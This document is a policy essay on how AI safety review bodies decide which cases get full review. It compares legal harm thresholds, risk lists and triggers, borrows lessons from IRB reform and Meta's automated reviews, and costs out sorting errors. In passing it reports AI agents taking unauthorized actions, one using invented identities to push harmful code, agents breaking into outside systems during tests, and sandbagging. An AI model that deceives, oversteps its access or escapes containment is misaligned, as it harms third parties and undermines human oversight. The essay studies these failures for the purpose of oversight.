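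Tests by the UK AI Security Institute raised a similar concern. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented false identities to win over the person in charge. A human rejected the code, and eWeek reports that investigators found no real-world harm. The institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the company's safeguards against hacking, so the tests don't show how the model behaves for ordinary customers. But a committee that ranked incidents only by damage would have put this one last, even though an agent had used deception to try to get dangerous code into software that other people use.

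Everyday harms can also warn of catastrophic risks. If a chatbot follows its rules about self-harm for an hour and then breaks them, it may also break its rules about weapons in long conversations. This is not certain, because companies often put extra monitors on questions about weapons. Checking would take little effort, but nobody would think to do it if the self-harm team never told the weapons safety team about the failure.

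This is a good argument for reading reports of small incidents, but a poor one for fully reviewing every harmless tool. Suppose the team from the calculation reads 200 short incident reports at 15 minutes each. That takes 50 of its 200 hours and lowers its catch rate on the ten dangerous cases from 86% to 78%. To make up the loss, the reports would have to help reviewers find flaws a third faster, for instance by showing which safeguard had failed. That seems achievable, whereas reviewing the ninety routine cases would have had to make reviewers ten times as fast.

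Companies have to report incidents before a review body can consider them. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six new incidents and published a procedure for reporting others, with outside auditors for the complicated ones. The procedure is voluntary, and Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that relying on companies' goodwill was not enough.

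## Rules that define what must be reviewed

A review body can reserve its time for dangerous cases only if a rule identifies them before anyone has studied them closely. Current laws and company policies set a threshold for harm, list particular risks, give criteria that a risk must meet, or name an event that triggers a review, such as a very large training run. Most rules combine these methods, and one method can easily miss a case that another catches.

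### A threshold of harm

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk mainly by numerical thresholds. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

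New York's RAISE Act now uses the same figures. The version the governor signed in December 2025 set the threshold at 100 or more deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An amendment signed on March 27, 2026, brought the law closer to California's, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

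The move from 100 to 50 probably changes few decisions. Nobody can tell in advance whether a misused model would kill 60 people or 120, so only the rough size of the number matters. OpenAI's own threshold starts at thousands of people, which is different enough to matter.

A reviewer applies a harm threshold by working out the worst realistic outcome and comparing it with the threshold. This restrains mission creep because reviewers have to connect their concerns to harm on that scale. If the threshold is 50 people injured at once, for example, a reviewer who wants to examine a chatbot's politeness has to explain how rudeness could injure that many people.

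The words "single incident" exclude a lot, however. Suppose a chatbot encourages suicidal users, and 60 of them die over a year after separate conversations. That is more deaths than the threshold requires, but probably 60 incidents. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
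- evading the control of its developer or user.

The threshold comes with a short list. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list and adds that a fall in share value doesn't count as property damage.

Companies can also omit part of a legal threshold when they copy it into their own policies. In its framework for legal duties, OpenAI mentions "greater than 50 fatalities" but leaves out the serious injuries that California also counts. This is only an example of severe harm in the framework, so the omission may have no effect. But a reviewer working from the company's document could overlook an accident that would blind 200 people without killing anyone.

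### A list of risks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

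These rules describe what must be reviewed, and the reviewer asks whether a case fits one of the descriptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* describes harmful manipulation as distorting people's behavior or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers." A company can't leave this kind of manipulation out of its assessment by arguing that nobody would die.

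A closed list would miss anything its drafters hadn't thought of, so the Code's four risks are a minimum. Companies must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples include risks to privacy, discrimination, the environment and "non-human welfare." That could expand the scope of review, as happened with IRBs, because almost everything a popular model does affects society somehow. But the Code limits additions to risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale. Bias in a hiring tool, for example, doesn't meet the first condition if a tool built on an older model would be just as biased.

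The list may still be closed in practice. OpenAI describes a process for identifying risks under its legal duties, but the framework currently addresses only the four on the list. The company may have searched widely and found no others. But companies have little reason to search hard, because finding a fifth risk mainly creates more work to assess and report it.

### Criteria for admitting a risk

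OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a list too, but a risk must meet five criteria to get onto it. OpenAI defined them in April 2025:

- Plausible: someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill using older tools, such as those available in 2021.
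- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to repair it.

If a model helps a beginner make a known biological weapon, the route to harm is clear, and testers can check whether the model's instructions work. An outbreak could kill thousands of people, and that harm could not be undone. The risk is also net new because a beginner could not have made the weapon in 2021, even though the weapon itself is not new. The fixed date is useful because if OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one, many small steps could add up to a serious danger without any single model seeming to add much.

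Criteria limit mission creep better than a bare list, because anyone who wants to add a subject has to argue for it on stated grounds. They also make it easy to exclude a risk, since failing one of OpenAI's five criteria is enough. The EU Code also mentions speed and irreversibility, but only as factors that contribute to the assessment. A slow, reversible harm can therefore still be a systemic risk under the Code, while OpenAI's criteria rule it out.

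In its later framework for legal duties, OpenAI looks for "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" instead of using the five criteria to identify risks. It includes manipulation there, even though it had excluded persuasion under the criteria. OpenAI still uses the criteria to decide what it tracks on its own initiative.

### A trigger in the activity

Some rules apply based on what a company is doing with a model, before anyone estimates the harm. The simplest measure is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations used in later fine-tuning. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

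The rule is easy to apply because a company can work out this figure before training starts. But the figure is a poor measure of danger, and the threshold becomes outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. If the threshold stayed the same, regulators would end up supervising models well behind the frontier without anyone having decided that they should. The experts suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or letting companies contest the presumption.

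From 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, since a small model built to design pathogens could take far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

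A test result, such as a model reaching OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks, is a better guide to danger. But a rule based on test results depends on somebody running the right test in time, and OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

Wider access can also trigger a review. The Code calls for lighter tests at points that companies choose during a model's life. It suggests basing these points on time, compute, stage of development, user access or "affordances," such as the tools and systems the model can use. California requires large developers to describe how they review risks when they decide to release a model "or use it extensively internally." OpenAI's rule on protection against misaligned models applies to "large-scale internal deployment."

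The terms "extensively" and "large-scale" both suggest counting users or copies, which is a poor measure of an agent's risk. One agent with the passwords to a company's live systems could do more damage than a thousand that only suggest code. A better trigger for review would be any new permission that lets a model change or delete something important.

### Three cases under the four rules

The table shows whether each rule would send three hypothetical cases to review. In the first, a company's coding agent used to suggest changes to engineers, and the company now lets it install them directly on production systems, the live systems that customers rely on. In the second, a company's customer chatbot is curt and sarcastic. In the third, a company finds that its new model changes people's political views much more often than skilled human campaigners do.

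| Case | State harm thresholds | EU list | OpenAI's criteria | Activity trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with production access | Only if a failure could be enormous | Yes, for loss of control | Only if the model has a tracked capability, such as hacking | Yes, if new access is a trigger |
| Sarcastic chatbot | No | No | No | Possibly, if it runs on a new model |
| Unusually persuasive model | Rarely | Yes, for manipulation | No | Only if it is large, newly released or tested for persuasion |

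The state laws require an estimate of the worst loss the coding agent could cause. An agent that runs payments for thousands of banks might cause more than $1 billion in losses, while one that runs a recipe website would not. Even a costly outage might not count, because lost sales are not obviously damage to property. OpenAI's criteria are weak here for a different reason, which is that they apply to capabilities, and only the agent's permissions have changed. A trigger based on access catches the case immediately, which is the right result because the new permissions created the danger.

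A committee can dismiss the sarcastic chatbot in minutes under the first three rules, but perhaps not under an activity trigger. If the chatbot runs on a new frontier model, California requires the developer to publish a report at release, and a large developer must include its assessment of catastrophic risks. The report makes sense for the model but has nothing to do with the chatbot's tone. A committee already reviewing the model may start discussing the tone too, much as IRBs began correcting consent forms. The company might also have to publish the report again if it counted a fix to the tone as a "substantially modified version," though few such fixes should qualify.

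A chatbot's tone can be deadly, for instance if it warmly agrees with users who want to kill themselves. Even so, this problem would not meet the state thresholds or OpenAI's criteria. The EU Code mentions public mental health among its further examples, but the risk would have to be specific to advanced capabilities, and older chatbots can be just as agreeable. The problem therefore falls to the team that handles present harms.

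The rules disagree most about the persuasive model. Europe requires an assessment, while OpenAI's criteria exclude persuasion. The state laws would cover the model only if persuasion led to one of their three kinds of conduct. They mention theft by false pretenses, so a model that swindled people out of more than $1 billion on its own could qualify if the thefts formed a single incident, but a model that swung an election would not. A trigger based on test results works only if the company tests for persuasion, and a company that has taken persuasion off its list has less reason to test for it.

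These disagreements arise partly because the rules are good for different purposes. New access or a planned release is a good reason to look at a case briefly. Reviewers can use a list to see what to look for, and criteria help the company decide what belongs on the list. A harm threshold is most useful later, once reviewers know enough to judge whether a danger is serious enough to delay the model. If a company uses the threshold to decide which cases to look at, its staff must judge how serious the danger is before anyone has reviewed the case.

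### Dangers that nobody can measure yet

Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's criteria cover only specific dangers that people have already named and can measure. He thinks defending only against moves one can lay out in detail is "doomed," especially when models act autonomously. OpenAI's first framework explicitly called for preparing for "unknown unknowns." Under the second, the company revises its list once a new risk becomes known. Mowshowitz considers this a completely different approach, because the old category was meant to make the company take such dangers seriously before anyone could identify them.

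He also objects to the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he traces to Meta. He accepts part of the reasoning, that there is good reason to leave out harms people can notice and deal with after they start. But a very persuasive model might convince the people who would otherwise step in that nothing was wrong. The harm would then build slowly, and although each step would be reversible in theory, nobody would want to reverse it.

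This is a strong argument against excluding persuasion, though it depends on a model far more persuasive than any Mowshowitz shows to exist. It may also support reading the criterion differently, since a harm that destroys people's will to repair it could reasonably count as irremediable. Persuasion would then meet the criterion.

OpenAI's insistence on measurement also has some merit. As IRBs found, a committee that must consider every imaginable danger has no obvious place to stop. It is hard to consider such dangers without spending too much of the committee's time on them.

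OpenAI's Research Categories cover risks that don't meet all five criteria. For each risk, OpenAI promises to work out how it could cause severe harm, develop ways to measure it and publish summaries where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and considers whether to recommend changes. Some categories already affect decisions. For example, if a model sandbags (deliberately does badly on a test), OpenAI must find a way around this or assume a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do.

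This approach works fairly well for dangers that people can identify but not yet measure. It helps less with dangers that nobody has identified, and it didn't help with persuasion, which OpenAI moved outside the framework.

Reviewers could catch some of the risks that the rules don't list by reserving a small part of their time for them. In the earlier calculation, a team with 200 hours and ten dangerous cases caught 86% of the flaws. If it reserved 20 of those hours, each case would get 18 hours, and the team would catch 83%. It would miss about 0.3 more flaws per round of ten cases, so the reserve makes up for the loss if it uncovers one equally dangerous, unlisted flaw in roughly every three rounds. These numbers are assumptions, but the loss is likely to be small in practice too, because reviewers usually find the least in their last hours on a case.

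Reviewers could spend the reserve on strange test results, near misses and worries that staff raise. To stop the reserve from growing, the company should fix the hours in advance and require a decision on each subject by a set date. Reviewers could propose adding the subject to the list, pass it to another team or drop it.

The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter saw a similar need at the AI Office, the EU body that enforces the rules for advanced models. They found that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to watch the frontier of AI and consider its implications for the office. They recommended a separate foresight unit. Reviewers at a company with a release every few weeks are likely to have the same trouble, so they will lose the reserve unless somebody protects it.

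### Exemptions for research

A rule about what to review also has to deal with research, because companies build and test dangerous models long before they release them. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. The EU's AI Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" on models that are not yet on the market, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). This exemption does not cover real-world testing.

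The break-ins of summer 2026 led to a dispute about what this means. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and some of Anthropic's Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI and Anthropic could both say they were doing research at the time.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), some lawyers believed the exemption put testing out of the law's reach. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. In its first requests to leading developers, the office asked, among other things, whether their models run in environments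 they can't break out of.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the European Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, despite the exemption. Officially, the Commission had only asked for information and was assessing the replies.

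The argument for the exemption is that OpenAI did not plan to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, so on a literal reading the law never applied to it. Exempting research also has a practical benefit, since companies may test their models less if every test brings legal duties.

The main counterargument is that an agent attacking a real company is no longer in a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act can't create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent gets out. The exception for real-world testing supports this view, but not conclusively, because it may refer only to tests deliberately run in the real world.

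The Commission has also suggested that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. That could bring a great deal of research under the law, since AI companies use their own models constantly. The Commission plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He thought legislators would need to update the law if the broad reading of the exemption was correct.

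The Belmont Report distinguishes research, which needs a board's review, from practice, which doesn't. It defines practice as treatment meant only to benefit the patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, and research as work that aims at generalizable knowledge. A doctor who tries an unusual treatment isn't doing research merely because the treatment is new, although the commission wanted researchers to study radically new procedures formally at an early stage. A project that combines practice and research needs review, however small the research element.

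The lines differ because the rules are meant to protect different people. A medical experiment puts its subjects at risk partly for the benefit of others, so the danger begins with the research. The AI Act mostly assumes that a model endangers the public once it is on the market. That is usually reasonable, but the July break-in showed that it can be wrong.

Both lines also depend on the work's purpose, which may have little to do with its danger. Intensive-care patients faced the same handwashing rules whether the Keystone team was improving care or studying it. Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack if OpenAI's agent had been writing code for staff instead of taking a test.

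An exemption based on containment would fit the danger better. A company could test a model without outside review if the model could not reach other people's systems and was too weak to break out. Most academic work and small experiments would stay exempt. If a company wanted to test the hacking ability of its strongest model with reduced safeguards, someone would have to examine the test environment first. The Belmont Report calls for review of any activity that has an element of research. A similar rule that required review for any network connection would go too far, because almost every AI experiment runs on a computer that has one.

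Companies would still have to judge whether their own containment was adequate, and OpenAI's was inadequate. The exemption should therefore end as soon as a model reaches anything outside its test, whether or not anyone intended it to. The company would then have to report the escape and submit the rest of the experiment for review before continuing.

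## Sorting cases by risk before full review

Once a case falls under a review body's rules, sorting assigns it to no review, quick review or full review according to its risk. This can save most of the time spent on harmless cases, but only if somebody notices when a dangerous one is assigned to quick review. IRBs have sorted studies since the 1980s, and the 2018 revision of the Common Rule changed how they do it.

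### The questions an IRB asks

Federal agencies published the revised Common Rule in January 2017, two years before institutions had to follow it. The rule had barely changed since 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). HHS wanted to protect subjects better while reducing the burden on researchers.

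An IRB's office usually sorts a study by working through four questions:

1. Is it research, as the rule defines the word?
2. Does the researcher interact with living people, or use information or specimens that identify them?
3. Does the study fit an exempt category, and does that category call for a limited check?
4. If it isn't exempt, is it on the federal list for expedited review, with no more than minimal risk?

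A study that gets through all four without finding an easier track goes to the full board.

Under the revised rule, scholarly or journalistic work that focuses directly on the specific people it describes is not research. A summary by Simmons University (2019) lists oral history, journalism, biography and literary criticism among the examples. A historian who records the memories of a town's last coal miners can now stop at the first question and no longer has to argue about "generalizable knowledge." An ethnographer who lives among the same miners and draws conclusions about their whole community must go on to the next question, because under federal guidance the rule still covers that kind of work.

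The ethnographer's interviews may still be exempt. Before the revision, a funded study that recorded names alongside damaging answers needed expedited or full review. Now it can be exempt if an IRB member does a limited review, checking only whether the study protects people's privacy and keeps their answers confidential. The member doesn't assess the research design or the wording of the consent form.

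According to a William & Mary summary, the revision also exempted "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless experiments on adults who agree beforehand, such as having them solve puzzles in a noisy room. If the researcher plans to deceive participants, the exemption applies only if they have agreed in advance to be misled. This exemption is closer to Pattullo's formula than the 1981 rules were, because it depends on what the researcher does to people as well as on what information might leak.

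| Study | Before the revision | Since January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Oral history of named people | Most boards required review | Not research |
| Interviews with names and damaging answers | Expedited or full review | Exempt after limited review |
| Adults solving puzzles or playing a simple game | Usually expedited review | Exempt |
| Later research on stored, named blood samples | New consent, unless the board waived it | Exempt after limited review, if donors gave broad consent |
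| Minimal-risk study on the expedited list | Review again every year | No yearly review, unless the board gives a reason |

"Broad consent" means donors agree once to a described range of future research. The limited review then checks that a new study falls within that range.

A study moves to a stricter review track when a reviewer finds more risk than its category suggests. Expedited reviewers can't reject a study, so if they are unwilling to approve it, they must send it to the full board. But the rule presumes that a study on the expedited list poses minimal risk (HHS, 2018). A reviewer who disagrees must explain why in writing, and so must a board that wants to keep reviewing a low-risk study every year. This is clever because IRBs had learned to add scrutiny to produce a reassuring file, and the rule makes them justify the extra scrutiny.

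The rule is weaker on studies that change after sorting. Researchers must report changes to a study the IRB has approved, but the rule doesn't require this for most exempt studies. If a researcher adds questions about drug use to an exempt survey about commuting, the IRB may never hear of it unless the university's own policy requires researchers to report such changes.

### What the revision did to workloads

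Nobody appears to have measured how much the revision reduced the boards' review work. GAO found the federal counts of the boards' cases too unreliable to measure this, and the officials in charge had no better figures.

Molly Klote, who directed the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) for about six months, said of limited review, "In my heart, I didn't think it worked, but I didn't have any data" (Defino, 2025, *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule*). A plausible reason for her doubt is that someone still has to submit the study, and an administrator still has to open the file and find a reviewer. If most of the delay comes from waiting for review, shortening the review itself won't save much time.

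Other parts of the revision may have added work. It required institutions collaborating on a study to use a single IRB, which ought to prevent the kind of duplication that plagued British trials. But Klote had found this "incredibly difficult" in her previous job at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The VA couldn't send data to some university boards because the boards' computer systems didn't meet federal security rules, and it had to grant multiple waivers.

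Klote had a sensible plan to test the Common Rule through randomized trials. Federal agencies can waive parts of the rule, so they could, for instance, give some hospitals limited review and others a simple exemption. The VA had agreed to pay for a coordinator for five years, but the government dismissed Klote in July 2025 while the agreement was waiting for signatures.

Klote had also built a sorting tool at the VA. The researcher answers a branching series of questions, and the tool determines whether the project is research and sends it to the right office. Projects that weren't research went to the hospitals' quality managers, who should have been overseeing them anyway. Klote said the tool reduced the burden on research offices, though Defino gives no figures. Work on a version for all HHS-funded research stopped when she left, because nobody else knew the logic well enough to finish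 it.

### Less federal oversight

The federal office lost much of its capacity in 2025. The committee that advised HHS on research protections ended on March 31, according to OHRP's *SACHRP Committee* page. Public Citizen reports that the office shrank that spring to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength. Klote had arranged for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to pay for routine audits of the research it funds, but the plan ended after the official who had agreed to it retired.

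The case for wider exemptions is stronger when someone checks how universities use them. Even before the cuts, the office inspected only about seven boards a year, so less inspection was lost than it might seem. But the lost audits and experiments might have shown whether boards were assigning studies to the right level of review.

Some rules have become stricter. In March 2026 the NIH adopted the Common Rule's definition of "intervention," which covers manipulating a person's surroundings as well as physical procedures. SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026) notes that more NIH-funded studies must now register and report their results. This was a side effect of a change officials made to standardize federal requirements. The Food and Drug Administration proposed in 2022 to align its own rules with the revised Common Rule but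 had not finished by April 2026, so a federally funded drug trial may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

Sorting criteria can also go out of date. Research on data without names falls outside the Common Rule, on the assumption that nobody can easily tell whose data they are. The Congressional Research Service reports concerns that AI is making it easier to identify people from such data. The revised rule allowed for this by requiring regulators to re-examine the definition of "identifiable" within a year and every four years after that. AI companies could re-examine their own criteria much more often, since a test for "routine" that made sense for last year's model may be wrong for the current one.

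### Universities that unchecked the box

Some universities had reduced their caseloads long before the revision. The form on which they promised to follow federal rules had a box that extended the promise to all their research, regardless of funding. A university could uncheck it and apply the rules only where the law required them. In the 1990s more than three-quarters of institutions had checked the box, according to Relias Media's *Experts*. The main accrediting association later found that 51% of the organizations it accredited had unchecked it, and another 22% had promised to follow only the basic Common Rule, without the extra protections for groups such as children and prisoners.

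Institutions that uncheck the box can still protect participants. More than 50 research organizations joined a "Flexibility Coalition" to find lighter ways to review research that has no federal funding. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Flexibility Policy*, updated in August 2026, allows flexible review only if a study has no federal funding and poses no more than minimal risk. The risk condition matters more than the funding condition, because the same interviews are no more dangerous when a federal grant pays for them.

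These universities don't seem to have published what happened to their workloads or their research subjects. For years, roughly half of accredited organizations had unchecked the box, so researchers could have compared similar studies at organizations that had and hadn't. The lack of known injuries is only mildly reassuring, because no one was collecting reports of harm from unfunded studies.

OHRP's *July Newsletter* (2025) announced a plan to remove the box, and HHS introduced the new form in March 2026. Universities can still apply the Common Rule to all their research, but according to CITI Program, which trains researchers and IRB members, doing so no longer brings the extra research under federal oversight. The change removes one cause of mission creep that the Illinois White Paper listed. It also gives federal officials less reason to learn about injuries in privately funded studies,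 some of which are much riskier than interviews.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta reviews new products and features for privacy, safety and security risks before launch. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of the assessments people had been doing (summarized in Fortune, 2025). A product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks and what the team had to do about them before launch.

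Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sherman confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision but said, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said people would write rules in advance, such as when a product must delete data, and the system would apply them. It would send any problem it flagged, and any area the rules didn't cover, to people for review.

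The two accounts are compatible, since people may decide every rule while no one studies how the rules fit a particular product. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the system classifies an unusual product as ordinary, and Meta doesn't seem to have published that rate.

Meta has respectable reasons for this approach. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in forms before a review could start. Written rules also treat similar products alike, which IRBs have often failed to do with similar studies.

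Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't mainly judge them on privacy. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had turned into box-checking that missed significant risks. Another former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would create higher risks. Both had left the company, so they were judging the plan rather than its results, but Krieger's point applies to any system that relies on what the product team writes down.

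The advocacy group EPIC made a different criticism in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, arguing that automation can't make up for bad policies. It cited reports that Meta's chatbots held sexual conversations with minors. An automated system will apply a bad rule as reliably as a good one. A human reviewer might object to a bad rule, though Meta's human reviewers evidently didn't prevent this problem.

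In October 2025 Meta laid off more than 100 people who worked on risk (The Week, *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, 2025). Protti told staff that the company had moved from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) also reported that technology could now handle the routine work. The layoffs make it hard to believe Meta's statement a few months earlier that its plans had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

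By March 2026, AI was doing a first pass in most cases, and Protti wrote that the company's goal was to make manual processes "the fallback." Experts checked the system's work and concentrated on new and high-impact problems. The AI also filled in some documents beforehand. This saves time, but a busy engineer may accept a plausible but wrong answer, which then goes to the reviewer.

Automation has also made it easier for Meta to widen the scope of review. The new process started with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security, and Sherman expected it to spread to accessibility, intellectual property and copyright. Reviewers have a reason to resist extra questions that take up their time, but automated checks take almost none of it, so the questions can multiply until product teams stop reading them.

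### AI assistance for IRBs

Ethicists have proposed similar help for IRBs, such as language models trained on a board's own past decisions. A model could check whether an application is complete, whether the consent form mentions every risk in the research plan, and whether the board treated a similar study differently last year. These are good tasks for AI because a person can quickly check the answers. A model that assigned studies to tracks would need more careful testing, since a person might never review a study it wrongly marked exempt.

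Past decisions are a poor test of such a model because nobody knows how often boards were right. A model that matched those decisions perfectly would also have learned the boards' excess caution about questionnaires. A better test would use mock applications, some with planted dangers and some that are harmless but look alarming. Giving human reviewers the same applications would show whether the model does worse than they do.

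### What sorting errors cost

In the earlier calculation, a team with 200 hours gave equal time to 10 dangerous cases and 90 routine ones, and caught 18% of the dangerous flaws.

Suppose the team instead spends 15 minutes on each routine case. That takes 22.5 hours and leaves 177.5 hours, or 17.75 for each dangerous case. The chance of finding a flaw in that time is 1 − e^(−1.775), or about 83%. Skipping the routine cases entirely would raise it only to 86%.

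Suppose the sorters mistake 5% of the dangerous cases for routine ones. A 15-minute look has about a 2.5% chance of revealing the flaw, so reviewers miss nearly all of these, and the team catches about 79% of all dangerous cases. That figure would be 80% if reviewers spent the hours saved on the misfiled cases on the remaining dangerous ones. Sorters would have to misfile roughly four in five dangerous cases before sorting did worse than giving every case equal time.

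| Assumption | Hours per case in full review | Dangerous flaws caught |
|---|---|---|
| Equal time for all 100 cases | 2 | 18% |
| Perfect sorting | 17.75 | 83% |
| 5% of dangerous cases misfiled as routine | 17.75 | 79% |
| 10 routine cases sent to full review | 9 | 59% |
| 20 routine cases sent to full review | 6.1 | 46% |
| Perfect sorting, but the company halves the team's hours | 7.75 | 54% |

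In this example, excess caution does far more damage than a modest rate of misfiling. A nervous sorter who sends up 20 harmless cases "to be safe" cuts the catch rate nearly in half, and nobody will blame the sorter, because the missed flaws turn up in other people's cases. A simple remedy is to let full reviewers send cases back down. If they dismiss each of the 20 after an hour, they keep 16.25 hours for each dangerous case and catch 80%. IRBs have often lacked this habit, as members tend to find something to say about a harmless study once it is before the board.

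The last row of the table applies to companies that use sorting to save money. Halving the team's hours does far more harm than the misfiling, and the process would look just as efficient to outsiders.

By these numbers, automation also seems to be worth much less to a safety committee than to Meta. If AI handled all 90 quick reviews, the team would gain 22.5 hours and catch 86% of the dangerous cases instead of 83%. That gain would disappear if the AI misfiled about 4% of the dangerous cases and people would have misfiled none. A company with tens of thousands of cases would need a very large staff to spend 15 minutes on each, so some automation is hard to avoid. But errors also grow with volume, and a 1% error rate on 18,000 automated reviews a year would mean 180 mistakes.

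Sorters recognize familiar dangers and miss strange ones, so the misfiled cases probably aren't typical of the dangerous ones, although all this assumes they are. A sorting form that relied on OpenAI's own estimate of the model that broke into Hugging Face would have put that model on the quick track.

### Checking the quick track

A review body can look for misfiled cases by examining a random sample of quick-track files more thoroughly. Suppose that three of the 90 quick-track cases belong in full review, and auditors pick 20. The chance that they miss all three is (70 × 69 × 68) / (90 × 89 × 88), or 47%, so they have a 53% chance of picking at least one.

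An audit of 20 files that finds no mistakes is weak evidence that the sorting works. If the sorters misfile three of the 90 cases in each round, auditors would need to examine 48 files to have a 90% chance of finding a mistake in one round. Auditing 20 files in each of four rounds takes less work per round and has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Repeated audits are well suited to finding errors in the form itself, such as a missing question about new permissions, because the same error will keep producing misfiled cases. They are less useful if one mistake in the first round could be catastrophic.

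The audit takes time away from full review. An hour per file should be enough to see that a case was assigned to the wrong track, but seldom enough to find the flaw. At that rate, auditing 20 files takes 20 hours, and the catch rate on correctly sorted cases drops from 83% to 79%. A review body might therefore audit heavily when it introduces a new form and then cut back if it finds few errors.

Auditors can do better by choosing files with warning signs, such as a tool with access to customers' data or a team that has misdescribed a project before. If 30 of the 90 files have such signs and all three misfiled cases are among them, auditing 20 of the 30 gives a 97% chance of finding at least one. But if none of the three is among the 30, auditing only those files will find none of them, so some of the audit should stay random.

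When auditors find a case that wrongly skipped full review, the company should send it to full review and check other cases with the same answers. It should also count the cases that went to full review but needed only a quick look. Without that count, the sorters will hear only about the dangers they missed, and they will respond as IRBs did, by sending more cases to full review.

### Who should sort

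A product team knows its own project best, but it also has the most to gain from calling it routine. In 1995, federal officials facing a milder version of this problem advised boards not to let researchers exempt their own studies. A historian who wrongly claims an exemption usually puts a few people's privacy at risk. An AI company's team that wrongly calls its agent routine might save weeks before a launch, but it could cause far worse damage.

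The best compromise is probably for the team to supply facts and for somebody else to draw the conclusion. A team asked whether its change is significant may give the convenient answer. If it is asked instead whether the agent can now delete files on live systems, an engineer outside the team can check the answer against the permissions the company has granted. Fixed rules could then sort the clear cases within minutes, so the team wouldn't have to wait for a committee to review a harmless change such as a new button.

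Unclear cases should go to a person who doesn't report to the product's managers and whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch. OpenAI's framework already lets its Safety Advisory Group decide doubtful cases, but the group can decide only the cases that reach it. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, it treated the model as clearly outside the frontier category. A company can guard against missed cases by recording every case that skips full review, the answers that allowed it to skip, and the name of the person who accepted them.

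The person sorting cases should be able to order a short look without ordering a full review. If the only choices are to let a case through or delay it for three weeks, a sorter under commercial pressure will let too many through, and one who fears blame will delay too many. An hour with a specialist is often enough to tell which track a case belongs on. Any employee should also be able to ask for that hour, since the engineer who notices that an agent has acquired a new password may not have helped fill in the form.

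## Mandates, separate bodies and outside checks

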